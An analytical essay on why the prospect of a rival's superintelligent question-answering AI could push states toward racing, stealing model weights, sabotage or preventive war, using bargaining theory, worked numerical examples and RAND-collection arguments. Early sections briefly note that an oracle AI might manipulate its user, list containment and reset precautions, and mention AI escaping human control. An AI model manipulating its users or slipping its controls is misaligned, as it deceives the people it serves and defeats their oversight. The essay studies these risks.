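# How the prospect of a rival's superintelligent advisor creates incentives to race, steal, sabotage or attack

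## What a superintelligent advisor is and why rivals might fear one

A superintelligent advisor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions far better than any human expert but takes no action itself. People decide what to do with its answers. The holder is the state or firm that controls the advisor, or that others expect to control it. A rival is a state or firm that fears the holder's advantage. A rival that believes an advisor is coming has reasons to hurry its own project, steal the holder's system, sabotage the holder's work, or go to war before the holder can use the advisor. It takes international relations theory as much as computer science to judge how strong those reasons are and whether sharing the advisor or verifying limits on it could remove them.

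When two states distrust each other, one (the rival) may expect the other (the holder) to have, within a year, a system that gives superhuman advice on weapons design, intelligence analysis and diplomacy. Even if the holder has moved no troops and broken no treaty, the rival's government must then decide whether to act before the system is ready.

### Oracles and their users

AI researchers usually call a system that only answers questions an oracle. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives in the world on its own. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, and already superhuman, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter.

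Much of the writing about oracles concerns danger from the machine. An oracle looks safer than a system that acts directly because, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes, it can affect the world only through its user. It might still manipulate the user, so the paper lists precautions such as physical containment and a reset after every question. These precautions do not protect a rival, who fears the oracle's holder. An honest, obedient advisor is very useful to its holder even in a sealed room. As Bostrom noted, people may misuse an oracle that works exactly as its builders intended.

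A rival also can't count on the advisor remaining an advisor, because the holder chose to restrict it to answering questions and can reverse that choice. *Superintelligence 15* reports Bostrom's view that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI, and that each kind of system could more or less emulate the others. The holder could also ask the advisor how to design a system that acts.

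### Training, weights and computing power

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large collection of numbers called model weights. The weights determine what output the model produces from a given input, and training sets them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage outlines how training works. A language model first learns language and general knowledge from a large part of the internet's text. It then improves through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on harder and harder problems. Both stages require a great deal of data and computing power.

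A trained model's weights are a file. Computers load the file and do arithmetic with it to answer each question, which takes computing time. The weights largely determine how good the answers are, and the supply of suitable chips determines how many questions the holder can ask and how fast the answers come. Whoever copies the weights can skip the training but still needs the chips. Brundage expects that states trailing the United States will not be far behind, and that their main constraint will be the computing power available for adapting and running AI systems.

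No such advisor exists yet. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call superintelligent AI still only a theoretical possibility. They report that many people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived. AI already seems to be ahead in at least one skill that matters to diplomats, since a 2026 paper they cite, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. Rendall and colleagues also say that coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of a cycle in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Because these agents act rather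 than only advise, the leading systems of 2026 are not pure advisors either. Rendall and colleagues put the United States and China at the forefront, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Among firms, Brundage in 2025 named OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as the three leaders.

Most studies of the strategic problem model AGI or superintelligence in general rather than an advisor, and they often include autonomy in the definition. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, uses "AGI" to mean a system that reasons, learns and plans autonomously. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write of "powerful AI" that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Applying these studies' findings to a system that only answers questions requires inference. Arguments about what a government would do with better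 designs or forecasts carry over fairly easily, but arguments about self-directed drones or an AI that escapes human control need extra steps.

### How advice shifts power

A system that takes no action can still change what states are able to do, because people act on its answers. In the example, engineers ask the advisor how to make a missile harder to intercept, and a factory builds the improved missile. Analysts give it intercepted messages and satellite images and ask which of the rival's units are ready to fight. Diplomats ask how much the rival would concede before walking out, and open the talks by demanding that much. With enough such help, the state with the advisor could win more by force or threat than before, and its rival less. The bargaining theory of war explains why the prospect of this shift in power can make an attack look rational.

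Advice would take effect faster in some fields than in others. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that turning a brilliant idea for a weapon into a real one still requires factories, production processes and many small policy decisions, and that the armed forces then face thousands more choices before they can use it. The people who make these choices want different things and hold information that others lack. Fearon wrote about AGI, but his point probably applies more strongly to an advisor, which leaves every step of the execution to people. It seems weaker for intelligence and diplomacy, where a handful of officials can act on an answer the same afternoon. It barely applies to computer code, because if an officer asks for a program that disables an air-defence network, the answer is itself the weapon and someone only has to run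 it.

Fearon also sets limits on what any intelligence could foresee. If a general picks his line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no system can predict it before the order goes out. A system also could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. The rival in the example should therefore expect the advisor to improve the holder's odds, perhaps by a lot, but not to give the holder foreknowledge.

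Kreps describes uses of AGI that resemble an advisor's work. It would model the economic blowback from sanctions and a blockade's effects on domestic politics, estimate whether a proxy conflict will escalate, and alert leaders to hidden risks in their own strategies. She expects this to calm crises, because most escalate through misreading. But her argument assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress, and much of the benefit comes from simulations they share. If a state that has such a system keeps the forecasts to itself, its better judgement gives its rival another reason to worry.

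Advice may matter most when it is about AI research itself. Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. An advisor could contribute to this just by answering engineers' questions. A rival that is one year behind today therefore can't assume the gap will stay the same.

### What separates an advisor from a weapon

Four features of a superintelligent advisor complicate both rivals' fear of it and bargaining over it. It is hard to observe, its weights are easy to copy, its holder can divide access to it, and the same answers serve civil and military purposes.

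Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where, as Kreps observes, outsiders find it difficult to assess. Rendall and colleagues add that even direct assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Kreps suggests that energy use and the tracking of computing power could reveal development activity, though Brundage doubts that outside signals alone would show whether the computers are doing civil or military work. The rival in the example might therefore learn that the holder is training something large and still not know what questions it can answer. The advisor's use would be no easier to see, since its product may be a memo on a minister's desk.

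Unlike stealing a warhead, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The holder may not notice the theft, and the thief can make further copies. The holder could therefore lose its lead in a single breach. Ease of copying also protects the holder, because an attack that destroys a data centre may achieve little if the weights survive on a disk elsewhere.

Access can be divided because users do not need to have the weights. They send questions to computers that the holder runs, and the holder decides who may ask, about what, and how often. It could give an ally medical answers but withhold military ones, or open an account for the rival. Brundage mentions preferential access to some AI insights as a possible reward for states that keep to agreed safety standards. No comparable arrangement exists for a bomb. The weakness of shared access is that the holder can close the account.

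Arms-control specialists worry most about the overlap between civil and military use. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civil and military applications are nearly indistinguishable and it is deeply integrated into both sectors. An algorithm that organises a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Inspections intrusive enough to tell the uses apart would expose industrial secrets and military vulnerabilities. The problem looks even worse for an advisor. A turbine maker and a missile designer might ask the same question about heat-resistant alloys and get the same answer. An inspector enforcing a ban on military advice would have to read the questions put to the advisor, and a government's questions would reveal its plans.

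### Decisive strategic advantage as a belief

A rival's most extreme fear is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that no one else can stop its owner from getting its way. Patell and Guest's definition is slightly stricter, requiring that the owner can also keep this position indefinitely. They are far from sure that AI could provide such an advantage. The owner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which would be hard against a nuclear-armed opponent.

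A rival may still act on the belief. Patell and Guest suggest that security officials may worry more about the threat as AI advances, even while its technical possibility remains deeply uncertain. In the extreme version of the worry, the leading state would use its advantage to end another state's existence. Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence in the same RAND collection, holds that the actual pace and effects of AGI matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. His point applies fairly well to an advisor. The rival in the example has a year and poor information, and it has to act on an estimate of what the advisor will do for the holder, so it could launch missiles because of a mistaken estimate.

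Foreign governments may see a private company that holds a superintelligent advisor as an arm of its state. Patell and Guest cite the reaction to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers responded by treating the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A company that plans to sell advice to hospitals and banks could therefore provoke a foreign military, whatever its actual ties to its government.

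### Four responses, and two kinds of attack

A rival that expects a shift in power can race to build its own advisor. It can steal the weights of the holder's advisor or the research behind them. It can sabotage the holder's project through covert or limited damage that stops short of open military attack. Or it can openly attack the data centres, their power supply or the holder itself.

An open attack may be preemptive or preventive. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan et al., 2006), a RAND study of American security policy, distinguishes them by motive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and that striking first is better than striking second. The study's model case is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. A state attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it would rather fight sooner than later,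 usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. The study's classic example is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually forbids a preventive one.

A rival that bombs the holder's data centres during the year before the advisor is ready is making a preventive attack. The attack is preemptive if the advisor is already at work, the holder's forces are massing and the rival fires because it expects to be hit within days. Mueller and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and a crisis over an advisor could move from one towards the other. For example, a rival that begins to prepare a preventive strike gives the holder grounds to preempt.

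## When an expected shift in power makes attack rational

If a rival bombs the holder's data centres, both sides will lose lives, money and trade. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. The two governments could have agreed beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in, and kept what the fighting destroyed. An expected gain for one side is therefore not enough to explain a war. The explanation also has to identify what kept the two sides from a deal they both preferred.

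### Why a bargain normally exists

Fearon illustrates the point with two players who must divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, which is $50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, even one as uneven as $31 and $69.

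The same reasoning applies to states. Let the whole stake be worth 1, let p be state A's chance of winning a war, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to A and to its opponent B. A prefers a settlement to war if A's share is more than p − cA, and B prefers one if A's share is less than p + cB. The settlements between these limits are the bargaining range, which exists whenever war costs anything. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the range moves in A's favour but does not vanish. A holder that is already far stronger than its rival can therefore demand most of the stake, and the rival does better to accept than to fight.

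Fearon assumes that a war has one true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it; that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states; and that they can divide what they are fighting over, if necessary by paying each other or trading one issue for another. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, because the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to give up the prize.

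### The promise that the holder cannot make

A coming shift in power creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to honor the terms once it has grown stronger. For an advisor due next year, the argument runs as follows.

1. War would destroy things that both the holder and the rival want, so there are settlements today that both prefer to war.
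2. Once the advisor is in use, the holder will be able to win more by force or threat, and the rival less.
3. The holder will then demand a larger share, because the rival will have to accept it.
4. No court or police force stands above states, so nobody can hold the holder to promises it made while it was weaker.
5. The most the holder can credibly offer is therefore what it can hand over before the advisor arrives, plus whatever the rival will still be strong enough to insist on afterwards.
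6. If the rival expects more than that from a war today, it does better to attack.

Neither Fearon nor Powell was writing about AI. It is an inference that advice alone could shift the balance of power enough to make attack rational, and this is the weakest step in the argument if factories and armies are slow to act on the advice.

The argument requires neither malice nor misunderstanding. In Fearon's model, both governments know each other's aims and agree about who would probably win. The declining state attacks because it "fears the peace" it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. A rival might likewise attack because it expects to lose every later dispute with the holder over trade, borders and allies. The rival, too, has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept a worse deal, the holder would gain no leverage from its new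 strength. But the holder knows that by then the rival will prefer giving in to fighting.

According to Powell, bargaining breaks down when what the growing state could secure by war rises, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. For governments that care almost as much about future years as about this one, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of victory and d is the fraction of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the chance of victory has to rise by more than 25 percentage points for bargaining to break down.

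Fearon's historical case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But the promise was not worth proposing, because once Russia was stronger it would have pushed there anyway, since Austria would have had to give way. Fearon doubts that this logic produced the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it did make them much more willing to risk war. A reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On that view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A commitment problem over an advisor would give the rival a motive to attack, but nobody could infer from the motive alone that it would.

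### A worked example

Suppose a stake, such as control of a disputed region, is worth 1 a year for N = 10 years. The rival would win a war today with probability p = 0.5, and the winner takes the stake for all ten years. The rival loses c = 1 from fighting. Attacking now is therefore worth pN − c = 5 − 1 = 4 to the rival.

If the rival keeps the peace, the holder can give it at most the whole stake, worth 1, in the first year. Then the advisor arrives, and the rival's share falls to q in each of the nine remaining years. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + q(N − 1) = 1 + 9q to the rival.

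| Rival's share after the advisor arrives (q) | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.6 | Peace |

Attacking is better for the rival when 4 > 1 + 9q, or when q is below 1/3. A rival that expects to keep more than a third of the stake does better to accept the advisor, even though it could have had half without one. At q = 0.1 it attacks. If war also reduces the holder's payoff by 1, each side gets 4 from fighting, less than the 5 each would have received from an equal split that lasted the ten years. They can't sustain that split because the holder would abandon it in the second year.

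For other values of p, N and c, the threshold is (pN − c − 1)/(N − 1). Raising the cost of war to c = 2 lowers it to 2/9, so the rival accepts a much worse peace before attacking. A longer horizon raises it. If the stake lasts 50 years and war still costs 1, the threshold is about 0.47, close to the half that the rival could win today, because almost all of the stake lies beyond the advisor's arrival. That result depends on treating the cost of war as a single payment, as Fearon does. Powell prefers to assume that war destroys a fraction of the stake. If the fraction is a fifth, attack is still worth 4 over ten years, but the threshold for 50 years is only about 0.39.

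Delaying the advisor does not by itself remove the incentive to attack. Suppose the advisor is due after three years instead of one. At the start of the third year, eight years remain, so war is worth 3 to the rival and peace at q = 0.1 is worth at most 1.7. The rival could therefore collect concessions for two years and attack in the third.

### Whether the attack would work

The figures assume that a war could stop the advisor. Suppose instead that a copy of the model weights survives. The rival then receives a tenth of the stake in each of the ten years and still loses 1 to the war, for a total of 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0. Attacking now beats peace, which is worth 1.9, only if the rival has more than a 47.5% chance of stopping the advisor. A government that thinks the holder has backups in places it can't reach should be less inclined to strike.

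Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, an American project to build it would give China and Russia a rational motive to attack data centres and chip factories. They allow exceptions if the adversaries do not grasp what the technology means, the project stays secret, or the adversaries believe they can win the race themselves. Their argument concerns a system that could overcome nuclear deterrence, and it requires a very rapid leap in military power, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. An advisor would probably produce such a leap less easily, because acting on its advice takes time.

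Nuclear weapons change the calculation more than anything else. At q = 0.1, the rival gains 4 − 1.9 = 2.1 by attacking rather than staying at peace. Suppose attacking also risks a nuclear exchange, which the rival counts as a further loss of 100. A 2.1% chance of an exchange adds an expected loss of 0.021 × 100 = 2.1, which cancels the gain. Few governments could be confident that a raid on a nuclear power's most valuable project carried a smaller risk.

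Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as the advantage it was trying to prevent, but argue that the attacker might expect to keep the war limited, for example by using cyber operations or conventional weapons, because the victim would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The rival may also fear catastrophe if it does not attack. If it believes that peace carries a 5% chance that the holder will destroy it, which it also counts as a loss of 100, the value of peace falls from 1.9 to −3.1. It would then accept up to a 7.1% risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest likewise argue that an adversary that fears for its sovereignty could consider the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking. Nuclear deterrence is therefore least reliable against a government that thinks the advisor threatens its existence.

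### Shifts in power that the rival cannot see

A state chooses whether to build the advisor and can anticipate its rival's response, which the worked example leaves out. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that much depends on whether the rival can observe that choice. They attribute most large, rapid shifts in power to military investment, and Monteiro adds in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely produces such shifts. If adversaries can observe the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to complete it in secret and present its adversaries with a fait accompli. Its adversaries know this and may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

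In an illustrative case, the two sides start with an equal split and war costs each of them 1. A holder that forgoes the advisor keeps 5 over ten years. If it builds the advisor openly and the rival attacks, it gets only 4, so forgoing the advisor is better. If it builds in secret and succeeds, it receives 0.5 in the first year and 0.9 in each of the next nine, for a total of 8.6. A secret project is therefore worth trying if the chance of detection is below about 78%.

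If the rival doesn't attack, it gets 5 if the holder really is abstaining and 1.4 if a secret project succeeds. If it attacks, it gets 4. Attacking is therefore the better choice when the rival thinks the chance of a secret project is above about 28%. So a government could rationally start a war even if it believes the holder is probably abstaining.

An advisor seems to fit the more dangerous of the two cases Debs and Monteiro distinguish, because its capabilities are hard to observe from outside. Deterrence also requires that the holder be able to forgo the advisor. That is harder when the same system would help hospitals and engineers, or when a private company is building it for profit without any government decision. In that case the shift in power looks more like economic growth, which the threat of war is less likely to stop.

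### Whether the holder could bind itself

The commitment problem would disappear if the holder could bind itself in advance. Fearon points out that a rising state can have reason to give away some sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. European diplomats once practised this as "compensation", in which a state that gained territory sometimes let the others gain some too. Sharing the advisor would be a modern equivalent if the rival could count on keeping what it received.

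A promise of good behaviour is harder to believe, for two reasons that Patell and Guest describe. A penalty that would deter the holder from breaking its word today may look trivial once AI has made the holder far richer and stronger. The holder's intentions may also change, either because new officials take over or because the prospect of dominance changes what the current officials want.

They also think the rival may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the holder will obtain one, or that the holder would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to last until then. In the worked example, suppose the holder promises half the stake in every later year, and the rival expects a tenth if the holder breaks its word. Peace is then the better choice for the rival if it thinks the holder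 is more than about 58% likely to keep the promise.

*Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which promises work even better. The declining state does not know whether its interests conflict with those of the rising one, so it hedges with limited containment short of war. Hedging reduces what a hostile rising state could gain by pretending to be friendly, which makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions, strong enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. War remains rational only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. A rival facing the holder of an advisor might hedge by building up its own AI industry and defences while watching how the holder behaves. Fearon, by contrast, assumes that both sides want the same stake. Whether attack is rational therefore depends mainly on how much the holder and the rival have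 to fight over, which the theory cannot settle.

Even without a shift in power, Powell explains, war may become rational if preventing a shift is expensive enough. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government might have to consider starting the war at the best moment it could choose. A rival could face a similar choice if it had to spend heavily every year to stay level with the holder. In the illustrative figures, an equal split is worth 5 and war is worth 4. An AI race that costs the rival more than 0.1 a year would make war the better option for the rival, provided that victory ended the need to race.

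### Whether better advice would prevent the war

Fearon's other cause of war between rational states is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If both players in his $100 example feel certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Comparing what they know could solve this, but each also wants a good deal, so it is tempted to exaggerate its strength, or to hide it and keep the advantage of surprise. Statements alone are therefore not very credible. For example, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg when Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

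A superintelligent advisor ought to reduce some of these errors. Fearon lists three reasons why governments may disagree about who would win: emotional bias, the complexity of war, and secrets. Better analysis should help most with complexity, and perhaps with bias if leaders listen. The benefit could be substantial, because Fearon suggests that difficulty in working out what would happen may cause more disagreement about relative power than secrets do. If secrets about military strength were often decisive, a rational leader who saw an opponent stand firm would conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a leader reasoned this way during a crisis.

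Secrets are a harder problem, and the advisor would create more of them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of victory if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, so they refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them, because they had no reason to believe its claims and because explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled it. The holder of such an advisor would be in Japan's position. If the advisor found a flaw in the rival's air defences, the holder could not prove it had this advantage without revealing the flaw, which the rival could then repair.

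Leaders might also place too much faith in the answers. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent promotes peace only when the available information justifies it. Leaders and their human advisers often claim more precision than they have, especially when the people making the estimates leave out the officials who run diplomacy or when the leader has no combat experience. In those conditions, greater certainty can make war more likely. A president who stopped consulting the foreign ministry and relied on the machine might run the same risk, unless the machine stated its uncertainty accurately and the president took it into account.

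Accurate information can also lead to war. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Germany partly because nobody knew how much Hitler wanted. As his aims became clearer, war became more likely. A few days before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Superhuman advice could have the same effect by showing a previously optimistic rival that the coming shift is large and that the holder will not keep its promises afterward. In the worked example, everyone has accurate information, and the rival attacks at q = 0.1 because it has forecast its future correctly.

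## How beliefs about the advisor shape the danger

The rival in the worked example knew when the advisor would arrive and how large its own losses would be afterwards. A real government would have to guess both, so it could bomb a project that posed no threat or fail to act against one that did.

### Four beliefs behind an attack

Leaders who attack to stop a rival's advisor probably believe that it will exist soon, that it will be decisive, that the rival's lead will last, and that the rival will use it against them. Doubt about any one of these beliefs weakens the case for attacking, even if the others seem certain.

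Small doubts about each belief can add up to a decision not to attack. In the earlier figures, attacking was worth 4 to the rival. Suppose that the rival's yearly share falls to a tenth if all four beliefs are true and stays at half if any of them is false. If the holder also concedes the whole stake in the first year, peace is worth 1.9 if all four are true and 5.5 otherwise. Attacking is then better only if the rival puts the chance that all four are true above about 42%. A government that is 80% sure of each belief, given the ones before it, puts that chance at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, and keeps the peace. At 85% each, the chance is 52% and it attacks. Lowering just one of the four from 85% to 65% brings the chance back down to 40%.

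This is less comforting if leaders fear destruction rather than bad bargains. Leaving aside the risk of nuclear war, if they count destruction as a loss of 100, as before, and otherwise expect to keep their half, a 1.5% chance of destruction makes attack and peace equally attractive.

Experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Vaynman and Volpe assume AGI could emerge in the early to mid-2030s. Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s, and thinks armies and governments will then need more than a few years to absorb it. Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years. A leader who accepts her estimate has little reason to bomb a rival's data centre this year, but could still attack later, when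 the shift seems closer.

If leaders think the advisor will come soon but change little, they can compete over it as they do over other useful technologies, such as aircraft engines. If they think it will change a lot but expect to catch up with a rival within months, they will see little harm in waiting. Vaynman and Volpe expect no substantial gap between the major powers, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models compete well with Western ones on key tests. They add that a leading state would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, which should discourage it from taking risks that depend on that lead.

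Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be "fast followers", content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to put it to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive, since it would interrupt the research that Chinese spies were trying to collect. A rival that doubts the holder's lead will last may therefore be less likely to attack the data centres and more likely to steal the model weights.

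The fourth belief concerns the holder's intentions. Britain would be unlikely to attack an American advisor, however powerful. Mueller notes that the United States would not have to worry about a Chinese preventive attack if Beijing welcomed American leadership in AI, though he calls this an ambitious hope at present. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that a private American laboratory had built. They could then distrust the American government without expecting the advisor to serve it.

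### Whether an advisor could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon disputes the second belief in his contribution to the 2025 collection, arguing that AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that vulnerability, a state with a superintelligent advisor would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with a superintelligent system's help.

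A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation against a real enemy. Fearon therefore doubts that any system could reliably estimate its chance of success. For example, if a strike had to hit 100 separate targets and had an independent 99% chance of hitting each one, the rival would still have about a 63% chance of keeping at least one weapon.

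Fearon draws on the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that a defender can make its weapons arbitrarily hard to find by adding decoys, and that combining the data from all the sensors may be computationally intractable on any machine. A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system, but probably only temporarily, so the advisor's holder would still need to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

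Fearon thinks perfect defence is even harder. The rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle a small bomb into the country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances under water, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. It also takes time to turn an idea into a working weapon, so the rival can start on such countermeasures while the holder's factories are still tooling up.

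Wealth alone would not change this either. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous. Despite its superiority, the United States has been unable to make the Kim regime give up its weapons. Fearon would expect the same limit to apply if an advisor made its holder's economy and arms industry far more productive. In the worked example, his argument implies that after the advisor arrives, the rival's share of anything it would risk nuclear war over cannot fall close to zero.

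This argument covers only states that have nuclear weapons, however, and mostly concerns their survival. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, for example by improving targeting in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that he has no answer to a system that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object to his doubts about defining superintelligence at all. They reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable, since people once found viruses hard to conceive of too. That is a good reason not to be certain, but it does not explain how the holder would get past the decoys.

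### How a false belief could start a war

Mueller points out that beliefs matter more than facts, so peace could fail even if Fearon is right. Chinese analysts might, for example, wrongly report that an American advisor will locate every Chinese submarine by next spring. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate. Brundage likewise thinks a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

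Fearon doubts that better odds of success would tempt many leaders into a premeditated nuclear first strike, because few would think the gains worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues agree that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack. A false report about an advisor may therefore do much more harm during a standoff over Taiwan than in a quiet year.

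Mueller does not predict war, because even frightened leaders would have to decide that an attack would work and that they could accept the consequences. A state can influence that decision by protecting its AI projects, threatening retaliation or offering reassurance. He notes that wars between states are rare and that leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence would work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

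Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces when its rival is insecure, but the American government has relatively little influence over how AGI is described. Companies and individuals who want investment in AI gain from describing it as transformative, and foreign governments may hear them. For example, when an executive tells investors that an advisor will decide the balance of power, a foreign general staff may also be listening.

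Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should aim to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race or slow it down. Under their strategy, it would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it by force. Confidence that its nuclear forces would survive may have the same effect. Leaders cannot inspect a foreign advisor, but they can disperse their own submarines, which may reassure them more than a theorist's claim that the submarines cannot be found.

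### The ambiguous years before arrival

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI exists. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states know something powerful is coming but not how close anyone is to having it. She builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. A state that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assumes the worst and arms in response, or strikes early. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

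Kreps concludes that a fast and visible approach to AGI would be safer than a slow and secret one. She thinks it would be enough for governments and competing firms to follow test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, without developers publishing their code. They would then spend fewer years guessing and have better information to guess from.

Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A rival that saw the point of no return approaching that fast would have little time to check its information or negotiate. The Cold War became more stable only after what he calls a long gestation period, in which governments worked out the idea of mutual assured destruction and invested in diplomacy and talks between their armed forces.

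The bargaining theory gives another reason to separate speed from transparency. Suppose an advisor will eventually raise the holder's chance of victory by 40 percentage points. If the rise is spread evenly over four years, the chance grows by 10 points a year, well under the 25-point limit in the earlier illustration of Powell's condition, and the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain. If the whole rise comes in one year, it exceeds the limit. A fast approach, which was supposed to prevent war, could therefore cause one even under full transparency.

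Speed may also shorten testing, leaving a holder with less knowledge of its advisor and less evidence to show a worried rival. Brundage reports that companies in 2025 typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes some of the change to better-established safety procedures and some to competition.

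Kreps's case for transparency is stronger, but she acknowledges that it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If one state discloses its progress and the other hides its own, the open one may be at a disadvantage. She proposes that the two states move toward openness in small steps that each can check.

### What outsiders could see

A rival would know more about the holder's computers than about what the holder did with them. Brundage notes that only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the equipment for producing them, and that large training clusters require visible construction. Firms and governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power others have. They have more trouble finding out who controls it, because a country can run a data centre on foreign soil. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to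 get around American limits on chips. Better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, don't show up in satellite images.

Vaynman and Volpe are more optimistic about detecting breakthroughs because they expect private companies to remain in the lead and to publicise their progress for commercial reasons. But they warn that visible commercial work could serve as cover for military applications. Commercial work on an advisor could easily provide such cover.

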